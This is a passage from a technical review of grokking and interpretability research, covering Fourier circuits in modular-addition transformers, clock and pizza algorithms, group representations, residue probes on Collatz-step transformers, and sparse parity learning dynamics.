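During memorization, the network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, it comes to depend on the trigonometric calculation for its answers to those pairs, while its training accuracy stays perfect and held-out loss barely changes. During cleanup, weight decay removes the rest of the memorized solution, the embeddings and output weights become much more concentrated in a few frequencies, and held-out accuracy rises sharply.

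This result falls between late formation and late use. The representation forms late, taking most of the plateau to develop. By the end of the plateau, the network already uses it on the training pairs, but leftover memorization interferes on unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies at intermediate checkpoints, accuracy was higher than the full network's, so good answers were partly present in the scores before the network gave them. In this run, the last part of the delay came from noise that the network had not yet removed.

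Weight decay seems to drive circuit formation as well as the cleanup. The sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the trigonometric calculation did not form at all. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the general solution can reach a given training loss with smaller weights than memorization needs, so the optimizer can reduce the weights by shifting from memorization to the general solution. This fits their finding that dropout produced grokking when used in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

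The length of the phases varies with the random seed. All five runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. The amount of training data matters even more. Networks trained on at least 60 percent of the pairs generalized immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20 percent had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.

### The order in which frequencies form

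The key frequencies can appear at different times. The clearest record is 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a single run by an individual developer that closely follows Nanda's setup for p = 113 and includes a checkpoint for every 100 epochs. For each frequency, the developer found the plane in which the embeddings oscillate most strongly at that frequency, then measured what percentage of the variation in that plane has that frequency. The baseline is near 50 percent, and a clean circle scores close to 100.

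| Frequency | Epoch at which purity passes 90% | Share of variance at the accuracy jump | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4,100 | 14.4% | 20.2% |
| 21 | 8,400 | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| 44 | 9,600 | 14.3% | 27.1% |
| 26 | 10,300 | 8.5% | 17.3% |

Held-out accuracy passed 90 percent at epoch 10,017. Frequency 34 had formed a clean circle in less than half that time. One clean circle is of limited use, though, because with p = 113 a single frequency leaves a margin of only about 0.0015 between the right answer and the next-best answers. By the time accuracy jumped, two more circles were clean and a fourth nearly was. At that point, the four frequencies accounted for 54 percent of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 92 percent at the end of training, so much of the cleanup there was still to come.

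Some frequencies grew and then faded. Frequency 6 reached 2.8 percent of the variance by epoch 9,000 but fell to 0.1 percent by epoch 15,000. Frequency 25 reached 7 percent at epoch 12,000 before fading. An earlier run with the same settings, seed and data kept frequency 6 and ended with five frequencies. 575-lab attributes this to tiny GPU rounding differences that grew over 40,000 steps. The two runs are weak evidence about how often one frequency leads the others, but they show that the seed alone may not determine which frequencies survive.

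Researchers often plot embeddings along their two directions of greatest variance, but in the same run these plots looked alike for the untrained network and the fully accurate one. With four circles of similar size, those two directions hold only about 30 percent of the variance and mix several circles together. Projecting the embeddings onto the plane of each frequency separately revealed the circles.

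According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies of modular addition typically find that the last layer's geometry becomes visibly organized before the embeddings' geometry settles. A researcher who tracks only the embeddings may therefore conclude that structure forms later than it does.

Much larger networks show a similar concentration of Fourier power. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic mod 97. For subtraction, between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the power in the embeddings became concentrated in a few frequencies and the embeddings went from a shapeless cloud to a ring.

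### Dimension and loops

Fourier analysis requires knowing the numerical order of the tokens. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) instead used measures that depend only on distances between vectors. They trained two-layer transformers and simpler networks without attention on addition mod 113, 149 and 197, saving a checkpoint every 500 steps.

Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the vectors near a given point spread across. For the transformers with p = 197, it rose to about 20 to 25 during memorization and then dropped to about 5 at grokking. This suggests that the network first spreads examples out in many directions to tell them apart and later arranges them by a simpler rule.

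The team looked for circles using persistent homology, which links all points closer together than some distance and gradually increases that distance. A loop appears when the links first enclose a gap and disappears when they fill it. The longer a loop persists as the distance grows, the less likely it is to be due to chance. In the token embeddings, the persistence of the longest-lasting loop stayed near 0.08 during memorization and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network generalized.

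In a control experiment with up to 10 percent of the training labels shuffled, the transformers still grokked and the loops still tracked held-out accuracy. With 20 percent or more shuffled, the networks failed to generalize within 60,000 steps, and the loops largely lost their correlation with accuracy. The loops are therefore unlikely to be a by-product of long training.

In the transformers, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before topology did, while in the networks without attention the two changed at about the same time. Tang and colleagues take the lag to mean that a transformer first learns the right mapping and then tidies its representation. That seems to conflict with restricted loss, which begins to fall long before accuracy rises, but the two measures probably detect different stages. Restricted loss isolates the key frequencies, whereas distances between embeddings include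 all the leftover variation, so a circle can exist in one plane well before it dominates the overall shape. The lag also spans only two checkpoints, so its length is imprecise.

### Other modular operations

Addition typically produces a few strong frequencies, but other operations produce different patterns. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on various operations mod 97 and introduced two measures that can be computed from a checkpoint's weights alone. Both first split the embeddings at each frequency k into a cosine part μ_k and a sine part ν_k.

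Fourier Frequency Density is the share of these parts that are more than half as large as the largest of their kind. It is low when a few frequencies dominate. Fourier Coefficient Ratio compares the two parts at each frequency and averages over all K frequencies:

FCR = (1/K) Σ_k min(‖μ_k‖/‖ν_k‖, ‖ν_k‖/‖μ_k‖)

The ratio is low when either cosines or sines dominate. For addition and subtraction, the density fell as the network generalized, but the ratio stayed high. For multiplication, the density stayed at its maximum of 1 and the ratio fell. For ab + b, which combines multiplication and addition, both fell.

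Number theory suggests why multiplication looks so different. Multiplying nonzero residues amounts to adding exponents, so a network can use waves that are periodic in the exponent. When the residues are put back in counting order, each wave's power spreads equally over all nonzero frequencies. The wave also has either equal or opposite values at n and −n, so it contains only cosines or only sines. An embedding can therefore be highly regular without any spikes in its ordinary Fourier spectrum.

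On more complicated formulas, the transformers generalized more easily when the formula could be factored. When trained on 30 percent of the pairs, they learned (a + b)² but not a² + ab + b², which required 80 percent. The embeddings for a² + ab + b² never became concentrated in a few frequencies.

Furuta and colleagues also tested whether pretrained embeddings shorten the delay before grokking. They took embeddings from a network that had grokked one operation, froze them, and trained the rest of a new network on a different operation. Addition embeddings sped up subtraction and vice versa, but multiplication embeddings hindered both. So at least part of the usual delay seems to be the time needed to learn suitable embeddings. But networks with frozen random embeddings also grokked all three operations, so the later layers can build the necessary structure without trained embeddings.

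### Different algorithms with the same circles

Transformers with circular embeddings can use different algorithms for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call Nanda's algorithm the "clock" because it adds angles, and describe a second algorithm, the "pizza", that starts from the same circular embeddings. They trained transformers on addition mod 59 and found the pizza algorithm when they fixed attention to weight every position equally.

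The pizza algorithm begins by averaging the embeddings of a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum mod p have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is near. It can do this with absolute values, which are easier for an MLP to compute than products. The resulting score is

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

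The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are, because the midpoint of two nearly opposite points lies close to the centre, where the lines meet. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, but the pizza's scores are 1.00, 0.62 and 0.22.

The trained networks matched these predictions. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embeddings in the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 percent. This network was 32.8 percent accurate with one circle and 91.4 percent accurate with three. A network with ordinary attention got every answer right with three circles, and its scores did not depend on a − b in the same way.

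Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the learned attention the network kept and found a fairly sharp boundary between the clock and pizza algorithms. Networks tended to use the clock when attention was strong and the pizza when it was weak, and wider networks needed stronger attention to use the clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers met the team's strict test for circular embeddings, as did 12 percent or less of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

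In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the division into clock and pizza algorithms. They grouped the MLP units by frequency and studied the inputs to each group. Each unit mostly received the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, and the two waves usually had the same phase. They prove that when the phases match, the inputs form a filled disc, as in the pizza algorithm. The disc also appeared in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published, where two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

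If they are right, the MLP does nearly all the multiplication, and the attention heads in Nanda's networks matter less than they seemed to. But most of the networks in their survey trained on 90 percent of the pairs, and Nanda's networks generalized without a plateau when trained on that much data. The survey's result is therefore less informative about circuits that form slowly after memorization.

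*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a broader description that may cover both algorithms. It compares them to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders on division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. For example, at frequency 15 with p = 59, the candidates are about four apart. The right answer is the candidate in every frequency's set. The published clock and pizza networks both behaved this way.

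The dispute limits what Fourier power can show during the plateau. A spike at frequency 34 can show that the network has begun to arrange numbers on a circle, but not how it will combine them or whether the mechanism for combining them has formed yet.

### From frequencies to groups

The trigonometric algorithm is a special case of a more general one. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and that can always be undone. Addition mod p is one example, and composing permutations is another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on several groups and proposed that all of them use representations in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns each element a matrix, such that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element:

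ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The network stores the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is largest when c = ab. For addition mod p, ρ(a) is a rotation of the plane by the angle w_k a, and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)). Each Fourier frequency corresponds to one basic representation.

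Researchers can use this account to study the order of learning on a harder task. For the 120 permutations of five objects, the simplest nontrivial representation is the sign, which is +1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. In the main run, the network learned the sign around epoch 250, but it learned a four-dimensional representation, which tells all 120 permutations apart, only around epoch 50,000.

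The sign is a kind of parity that narrows 120 possible answers to 60, but it explains little of the final performance. Removing it from the trained network's scores raised the loss only to 0.0006, while removing the four-dimensional representation raised it to 7.23. An early parity feature can therefore contribute to the answers even when the final performance depends mainly on another feature.

Across 50 seeds, the sign representation consistently appeared early, but the number, identity and order of the other representations varied. Chughtai and colleagues adapted restricted and excluded loss to permutations and again found memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, with some overlap between the phases. In a separate run, held-out performance improved in two distinct stages as the network learned different representations at different times.

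### Measuring progress in retrospect

The main limitation of restricted and excluded loss is that computing them requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. Nobody could therefore have plotted their curves while the same run was still at epoch 3,000. The frequencies can't be taken from earlier runs either, because they change with the seed and, in 575-lab's case, changed even when the seed was the same.

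Choosing the frequencies after training also makes progress look smoother than it was, because the curves leave out any frequencies that grew for thousands of epochs and then faded, as frequencies 6 and 25 did in 575-lab's run.

One version of excluded loss can be computed without knowing which frequencies the trained model will end up using. For p = 113 there are only 56 distinct frequencies, so a researcher can delete each one in turn and record the largest resulting loss. Nanda and colleagues report that this gives broadly similar curves. Furuta and colleagues' density and ratio measures don't need a list of frequencies either, but their turning points nearly coincide with when accuracy levels off, so they give little warning. None of these measures has a known threshold that indicates accuracy is about to jump, so forecasting the jump requires other evidence.

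## Probing transformers that read numbers as digits

When a transformer reads numbers as digits, some residues are already in the input, so finding them with a probe is weak evidence that the network learned them. Gomezjurado's probes of Collatz transformers first seemed to show that a network learned residues tens of thousands of steps before it could use them. A later revision of the paper reversed this interpretation because probes could predict the same residues from an untrained encoder.

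### The Collatz task

The network has to compute a single step of the Collatz rule, so its target T(n) is n/2 for even n and 3n + 1 for odd n. The Collatz conjecture states that repeating this rule from any positive integer eventually leads to 1.

In the main experiments, n goes up to 10,000 and is written in base 8, so the input has at most five digits. A six-layer encoder reads these digits, and a decoder writes the digits of T(n) from left to right. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

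The last digit shows whether n is even, but applying the rule takes more work. Number the digits d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on from the right. In an even base b, digit i of n/2 is

e_i = ⌊d_i/2⌋ + (d_{i+1} mod 2) · b/2

so each output digit depends on only two neighbouring input digits. For 80, which is 120 in base 8, the formula gives 50, which is 40 in base 10.

Tripling is harder because carries travel from right to left, while the decoder writes from left to right, so the first digit it writes may depend on the last digit of the input. For example, 681 and 683 are 1251 and 1253 in base 8, and the corresponding outputs, 3n + 1 in base 8, are 3774 and 4002. Changing only the last input digit changes all four output digits.

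The trained networks had the same difficulty. With decoders of four different depths, final accuracy was at least 99.6 percent on even numbers but at most 93.6 percent on odd ones. Gomezjurado also trained a network without the odd numbers that have long carry chains. Its accuracy stayed almost perfect on even numbers but never exceeded 38.3 percent on odd ones. Parity is a small part of what a network has to learn here, which is mostly how carries propagate.

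### Early probes and late answers

Gomezjurado averaged the encoder's final hidden states over all positions and fitted a linear probe for each of the last four binary digits of n. The k-th binary digit from the right is

a_k(n) = ⌊n/2^{k−1}⌋ mod 2

The first is the parity of n. The first two together determine n mod 4, the first three n mod 8, and all four n mod 16.

| Binary digit | Residue it completes | Probe accuracy at step 2,000 | Later course |
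|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | n mod 2 | 99.7% | stays high |
| 2nd | n mod 4 | above 99% | stays high |
| 3rd | n mod 8 | above 99% | stays high |
| 4th | n mod 16 | 67.6% | peaks near 96% around step 130,000 |

The network got 38 percent of full outputs right at step 2,000, and its accuracy rose most near step 44,000. The first version of the paper gave the late-use explanation of the plateau, concluding that the encoder acquires residues early and in order from coarse to fine, while the decoder takes much longer to learn to use them.

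The pattern appeared in all nine combinations of width and depth that Gomezjurado tried, with probes for parity and n mod 4 passing 99 percent accuracy within the first few thousand steps. A 12-layer decoder-only network got no answers right after 200,000 steps of training on base-8 Collatz, yet probes on its early layers predicted n mod 2, 4 and 8 with at least 99.9 percent accuracy.

That last result should have raised doubts about whether the residues have anything to do with learning the task, since they are so easy to find in a network that cannot do it at all.

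### What the last digit already contains

The last base-8 digit determines n mod 2, 4 and 8, so the three probes that succeeded by step 2,000 all had targets that depend only on that input token. The fourth binary digit is the parity of the next base-8 digit, so the break in the table falls at the boundary between two input digits.

Probes on large language models have a similar problem, in that several successful probes may amount to one finding. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that 89 percent of the arithmetic concepts tested were decodable, counting each concept separately in each setting. But the directions used for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because the concepts were functions of the same digits.

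In the Collatz case, the probes read an average over positions, which can destroy the order of the digits. If each hidden state were just a vector for the digit plus a vector for its place, the base-8 numbers 12 and 21 would have identical averages, although the first is even (10 in decimal) and the second is odd (17). A probe could tell them apart only if the encoder combined digits and places in some way other than adding their vectors.

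Random layers are enough for a linear probe to recover residues, since probes on Gomezjurado's untrained encoder were perfectly accurate even for n mod 16. The encoder's attention and MLP layers combine digits with their places nonlinearly, and a linear probe can use the result.

The perfect score also undermines the coarse-to-fine account. If a probe can read the fourth binary digit before any training, the rise from 67.6 to 96 percent cannot be the encoder first acquiring it. Early training may have made the digit harder to read before later training restored it, or the difference may come from how the two sets of probes were fitted. Random variation between runs is a less likely explanation, since a second seed gave the same slow rise, but the curve still needs a measurement at step 0.

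The boundary between digits does matter in an untrained network when the probe reads only one position. At the last input position of an untrained Pythia-160M, Gomezjurado's probes were 100 percent accurate for n mod 8 but only 73 to 94 percent accurate for targets that need the last two digits, including n mod 16. Pretraining raised accuracy on those targets to 100 percent by step 1,000.

A better test is to probe for something the network has to compute, such as the first digit of T(n), which can depend on both ends of the input. The probe for that digit does modestly better on the trained encoder than on the untrained one. This is evidence of early learning, though much weaker than the parity probe's 99.7 percent score seemed to be.

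Other arithmetic tasks show a similar difference between inputs and results. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes probes on models fine-tuned to add numbers a and b up to 999. Ordinary fine-tuning alone made the residues of a and b decodable where the answer begins. The residues of a + b became much more decodable only after additional training on numerical targets.

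In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), the task is to extract one digit of a number N in base B, using the formula

⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

Probes could predict the intermediate quantities B^D, N/B^D and ⌊N/B^D⌋, where D is the digit's place, counted from 0 at the right. They could already do so to a substantial degree before the networks were trained, so an intermediate quantity can be decodable without being a step in the network's calculation. The final answer was most readable at the network's output.

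### Training accuracy and the length of the delay

Comparing the residue probes with the untrained baseline shows whether they detected early learning. Training-set accuracy is needed to tell whether the delay was grokking, because a network that keeps failing on its training examples is just learning slowly.

The long base-8 run used a fixed set of 1,000 integers, so at the standard batch size of 512, the network had seen each of them about a thousand times by step 2,000. Gomezjurado's revised paper reports that the networks fit their training sets within 1,500 steps, so the delay was grokking in the strict sense. It was milder than the best-known cases, though, because the network already got more than a third of unseen inputs right early in the plateau.

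The long delay appeared only when the training set had few distinct integers, and it shrank as the set grew. Early parity does not easily explain this, because the last digit is just as available to the encoder with 1,000 training integers as with 60,000. The number of examples probably matters because a small set contains too few of the digit and carry combinations that a general rule has to handle.

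### Carries and the choice of base

The base determines how far a carry can travel. To compute 3n + 1, start with a carry of c₀ = 1 at the last digit and move left. At each place,

output digit = (3d_i + c_i) mod b

c_{i+1} = ⌊(3d_i + c_i)/b⌋

The carry is always 0, 1 or 2. In base 8, a digit of 3 always sends on a carry of 1, because 3 × 3 plus any carry is between 9 and 11. A digit of 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, so it sends on a carry of 1 or 2 depending on the carry from the right. Similarly, a digit of 2 gives 6, 7 or 8, so it sends on a carry of 0 or 1. In 1251 and 1253, the 5 and the 2 therefore pass the effect of the last digit on to the first digit of the result.

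In base 6, this never happens. Three times a digit leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 on division by 6, and adding at most 2 cannot reach the next multiple of 6, so the outgoing carry depends only on the current digit. The same is true in every base divisible by 3. For example, 681 and 683 are 3053 and 3055 in base 6, and their outputs, 13244 and 13254, differ in only one digit.

Gomezjurado used this to measure how much the outgoing carry depends on anything besides the current digit. The measure is zero for bases divisible by 3, and Gomezjurado used it to predict, before training, which bases would need fewer examples. The next experiments drew training integers from the range up to 200,000 and recorded how many distinct integers a network needed to reach 90 percent held-out accuracy within 30,000 steps. Each cell gives the results for two seeds.

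| Task | Parameters | Base 6 | Base 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3n + 1 | 2.8 million | 762 and 740 | 6,433 and 6,565 |
| 3n + 1 | 11.1 million | 417 and 402 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 3n + 1 | 44.2 million | 381 and 360 | 3,711 and 4,334 |

Base 8 needed roughly 9 to 15 times as many integers. Numbers tend to be longer in base 6, so longer inputs cannot explain the difference. Decoder-only transformers also did better in base 6. With 1,000 training integers, their best held-out accuracy was 93 to 95 percent in base 6, about 15 percent in base 8, and 11 to 13 percent in base 16, which has the shortest inputs of the three. With 64,000 integers, accuracy was essentially perfect in all three bases.

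Gomezjurado also tested division by 3, rounded down. In long division, remainders move from left to right, whereas carries move from right to left. If 3 divides the base, the remainder passed to the next digit again depends only on the current digit. Bases 6 and 12 needed between 425 and 534 integers, while bases 8, 10, 16 and 20 needed between about 2,400 and 3,700. The direction therefore does not seem to explain the advantage. However, the measure failed to rank the four harder bases correctly, as their thresholds were in the reverse order of its values.

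An earlier experiment compared transformers trained on the full Collatz task for 500,000 steps in 15 bases. Accuracy ended above 99 percent in bases 6, 12, 18 and 24, at 97.3 percent in base 8, and at about 92 percent in bases 9 and 27. Bases 9 and 27 are divisible by 3, which makes their carries easy, but they are odd, so the parity of n depends on the sum of all its digits. The network needs parity to choose between the two branches of the rule.

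The network trained on base 2 did far worse. It memorized the 1,000 training examples and peaked at 56 percent held-out accuracy at step 16,000, with 89.5 percent of even inputs right but only 22.1 percent of odd ones. Soon afterwards, accuracy fell to zero and stayed there. Between two checkpoints, the encoder's representations collapsed from about five effective dimensions to one.

Exact-match scoring is hard on long outputs. If each digit is right with probability q, independently of the others, an output of L digits is fully right with probability

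q^L

If a model gets each digit right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, it gets all the digits right 86 percent of the time for three-digit numbers and 49 percent for 14-digit numbers. But length cannot explain the failure in base 2, where only 51 percent of individual digits were right, which is about chance. Gomezjurado first interpreted this failure as a sign that binary gives the decoder too little local structure. In the revised experiments, accuracy came close to 100 percent in every base, including base 2, with enough training integers, so the earlier failure came from training on a small dataset.

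### Learning one residue class at a time

The outputs of a network can also provide evidence about residues. A useful case is the long Collatz step, which starts from an odd number and runs to a later odd number in its sequence. It applies (3n + 1)/2 for as long as the result stays odd, k times in all, then halves k′ times until the result is odd again. The answer is

((3/2)^k (n + 1) − 1) / 2^{k′}

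For n = 9, one application gives 14 and one halving gives 7, so k = k′ = 1. For n = 13, one application gives 20 and two halvings give 5, so k′ = 2.

The last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine the counts k and k′. For example, the numbers with k = k′ = 1 are exactly those with residue 1 mod 8, which make up a quarter of all odd numbers. Transformers trained on this task in bases from 2 to 57 learn these classes one at a time. Their accuracy stays near 25 percent, then jumps to about 37, 56 and 71 percent as they learn new classes. They learn the classes in the same order in every base, but in some bases they stop improving early. Accuracy remains at 25 percent in base 3 and reaches 99.7 percent in bases 24 and 32.

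A network at 25 percent accuracy is perfect on inputs that are 1 mod 8, but it does not distinguish them from other inputs. Its wrong answers show that it applies the formula for k = k′ = 1 to every input, and that formula is correct for this class. For n = 13, the formula gives 10, twice the correct answer.

To reach the second level, 37 percent, the network has to use one formula for numbers that are 1 mod 4 and another for numbers that are 3 mod 4. In base 11, where training stops at this level, no single digit determines which class a number belongs to. Since 11 is one less than a multiple of 4, n mod 4 depends on the alternating sum of all the digits. A base-11 network that treats the two classes differently must therefore have combined information from the whole input. This is stronger evidence of a learned residue than a mod-4 probe on a base-8 encoder.

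How odd-base networks do this remains unclear. When the task is to output only k and k′, which should be easier, they get stuck answering 1 and 1. The order of learning is also hard to interpret, because each class is more common than the ones that follow it. Changing the training distribution to make large k more common left odd-base networks at or near zero accuracy, so frequency seems to affect whether the classes are learned at all.

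The point in training when a network's answers first depend on a residue is the latest point at which the network could have begun to represent it. The representation may have formed much earlier without affecting the answers. A probe can detect it sooner, but may also pick up information that was already in the input or that the network never uses. A probe therefore supports an earlier date only if an untrained network fails the same probe.

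The order in which outputs become correct may also differ from the order in which features become easy to read. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained on ordinary addition learned the digits of the sum from most to least significant, with every seed tried. The units digit came last, although it is the only one that never needs a carry. The two input digits that determine the residue mod 10 were available from the start, so output accuracy alone may not show when that residue becomes readable.

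### Modular exponentiation before and after a jump

In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) compared a network's embeddings before and after a sudden improvement. The network computed a^b mod c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. They wrote numbers in base 1000, so the modulus and the answer were each a single token. They trained a four-layer encoder-decoder on newly generated examples, 300,000 per epoch, so the improvement was not grokking in the strict sense.

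Accuracy depended mostly on the modulus. The network mastered a few small moduli, including 2, 4 and 10, within 100 epochs. Between epochs 1725 and 1750, its accuracy on 23, 46, 69 and 92, all the multiples of 23 in the range, rose together from about 20 to 100 percent. Accuracy jumped in a similar way for the multiples of 31, for those of 39 and for those of 47.

A shared calculation would explain this. A number's residue mod 46 follows from its residues mod 2 and mod 23. For example, an even number that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 23 must be 28 mod 46. A network that could already compute residues mod 2, 3 and 4 would need only the residue mod 23 to answer for all four moduli. The outputs fit this explanation but do not show that the network works this way.

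Africa and colleagues looked for matching structure in the embeddings of the tokens 1 to 100. They plotted the embeddings along their two or three directions of greatest variance at epochs 1725 and 1750, and coloured the points by parity, residue mod 5, smallest prime factor and other properties. Before the jump, even and odd numbers were not clearly separated. Afterwards, the embeddings lay closer to the centre but still did not form clear clusters for parity, residues or multiples of 23.

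This is weak evidence that the structure was absent. Plots of the directions with the greatest variance can miss a regular pattern in other directions, as the circles in modular addition show. Africa and colleagues also examined only the embeddings, while the shared calculation may happen in later layers. The token for 46 has the same embedding whether it stands for a modulus, an answer or part of the base a, so the embedding cannot contain the residue of a particular power. Probing the hidden states for a^b mod 23 at several checkpoints, with an untrained network for comparison, would show whether that residue became readable before epoch 1725 or only during the jump.

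## Experiments on learning the parity of hidden bits

A transformer that reads base-8 digits can easily get the parity of a number from a single input token. In sparse parity, the label depends jointly on several bits, and the network has to learn which ones, so any structure in the trained network must have formed during training. Much of the best evidence on how this happens comes from networks simpler than transformers.

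### Why a partly right guess gives no signal

Suppose the label is the product x₁x₂x₃ of three bits hidden among 40, each of them +1 or −1. The label is +1 for four of the eight combinations:

(+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −), (−, −, +)

In these four combinations, x₁ and the product x₁x₂ are each +1 twice and −1 twice. The same is true of the four with the label −1. If a learner uses only x₁, or only x₁ and x₂, each label therefore occurs half the time whatever values those bits take, because the bits it ignores are equally likely to make the label +1 or −1. The same argument applies to any number of relevant bits.

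Each random example rules out about half of the wrong guesses, so 20 examples are almost always enough to leave only one of the 9,880 possible sets. The hard part is searching for that set. As Barak and colleagues explain, a learner that can only measure noisy averages over the data needs on the order of n^k measurements to find k relevant bits among n, and gradient descent is roughly such a learner.

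Gaussian elimination is faster when the data is clean. It treats the labels as a system of equations and needs only about n examples, but it fails when labels are noisy. Neural networks evidently use a different method, because Barak and colleagues found that an MLP with 100 hidden units could learn a three-bit parity among 50 bits even with 49 percent of its training labels flipped.

### How gradients reveal the relevant bits

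Gradients carry a little information about single positions, even though the labels alone do not. Take one ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let all its weights start at 1 and let the loss be −y times the output, where y is the label. The average gradient for weight i is then

−average of y · x_i · [the sum of the inputs is at least 0]

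where the bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. If x_i is one of three relevant bits, multiplying y by x_i cancels it and leaves a product of two bits. If x_i is irrelevant, y · x_i is a product of four bits. The condition in the bracket is correlated with both kinds of product, but more strongly with products of two.

For n = 40, the average gradient has a magnitude of about 0.0016 for relevant weights and 0.00013 for irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues call this roughly twelvefold difference a Fourier gap. Both gradients are very small compared with the noise. Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the average, so it takes roughly 200,000 examples just to reduce the noise to the size of the larger gradient.

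With an odd number of relevant bits, the signal vanishes if the neuron is activated by exactly one string in each pair of opposites. In this example the signal remains because strings with equally many +1s and −1s activate the neuron, and so do their opposites. In trained networks, bias terms can break the symmetry, and some of the networks fail without them.

Barak and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks can learn from this gap when k is even, the starting weights all have the same magnitude, and the batches are very large. Their experiments also succeeded with small batches and ordinary random starting weights, which the proof does not cover.

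### How long the search takes

Barak and colleagues tested 15 configurations of simple networks. These included MLPs with 10 to 1,000 hidden units, single neurons with oscillating activation functions such as sine, and "PolyNets", which multiply k weighted sums together. The inputs had 10 to 30 bits, 2 to 4 of them relevant. Given a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached perfect accuracy in at least 5 of 25 trials at every batch size from 1 to 1,024.

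Training time grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the network. When k = 3, doubling the number of bits multiplies the time by 8^α, whereas each added bit doubles the time needed to search through subsets of every size. The exponent increased for larger n, so the power law holds only for small problems.

The transformer, which had one layer with 128 attention heads, was less robust. It matched the other results only with batches of at least 16. With plain gradient descent it learned only a few of the smallest problems, so the team used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Chou and colleagues later reused this design to learn a three-bit parity among 40 bits. They also trained it with a version of Adam, but used plain gradient descent for their MLP.

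The timing of the runs is evidence against the network finding the answer by random search, although random search would fit the long plateau and sudden drop in error. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, yet none of a million runs finished early. Runs with the same starting weights and different data took similar times. If the search were random, making an MLP much wider should act like running many searches at once, but it did not speed up learning as expected.

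### Slow growth behind a flat accuracy curve

An idealized PolyNet shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. Divide the input into three groups, each with one relevant bit, and let the network compute one weighted sum per group and multiply the three. The average gradient for every irrelevant weight is zero. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so if all weights start at 1, the relevant ones follow

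dw/dt = w², which gives w(t) = 1/(1 − t)

The relevant weight becomes infinite at t = 1, the end of training, while the irrelevant weights stay at 1. With 100 irrelevant bits in a group, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 10, which can outweigh the relevant bit until its weight grows to a similar size.

| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | about 50% |
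| 70% | 3.3 | 49% |
| 90% | 10 | 34% |
| 95% | 20 | 7% |
| 97% | 33 | under 1% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weights are already twice as large as the others, which is enough to identify the hidden bits, but accuracy is still at chance. This is because the irrelevant bits outweigh the relevant one in each of the three sums, not because of how the network multiplies the sums. The structure forms gradually, but late. Barak and colleagues prove that for three or more relevant bits, the share of training time spent with an error above 49 percent approaches 100 percent as the groups get larger.

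Real networks behave similarly. In a single sine neuron and a 10-unit MLP, Barak and colleagues saw the weights on the relevant bits grow throughout the plateau, and the loss fell only once these weights had overtaken all the others. They also tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose steadily while accuracy was flat, and faster than random drift would explain. Unlike restricted loss in modular addition, it can be computed during training without knowing the solution.

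They did not make these weight measurements on the transformer. A later paper, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), reports a similar pattern in transformers trained on fresh data for a different task. Their loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped suddenly, but a measure of progress in their attention patterns rose gradually before the drop.

Some networks learn sparse parity without a plateau. In MLPs with 1,000 hidden units that raise their inputs to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the start when batches were large, so the task alone doesn't determine the shape of the error curve.

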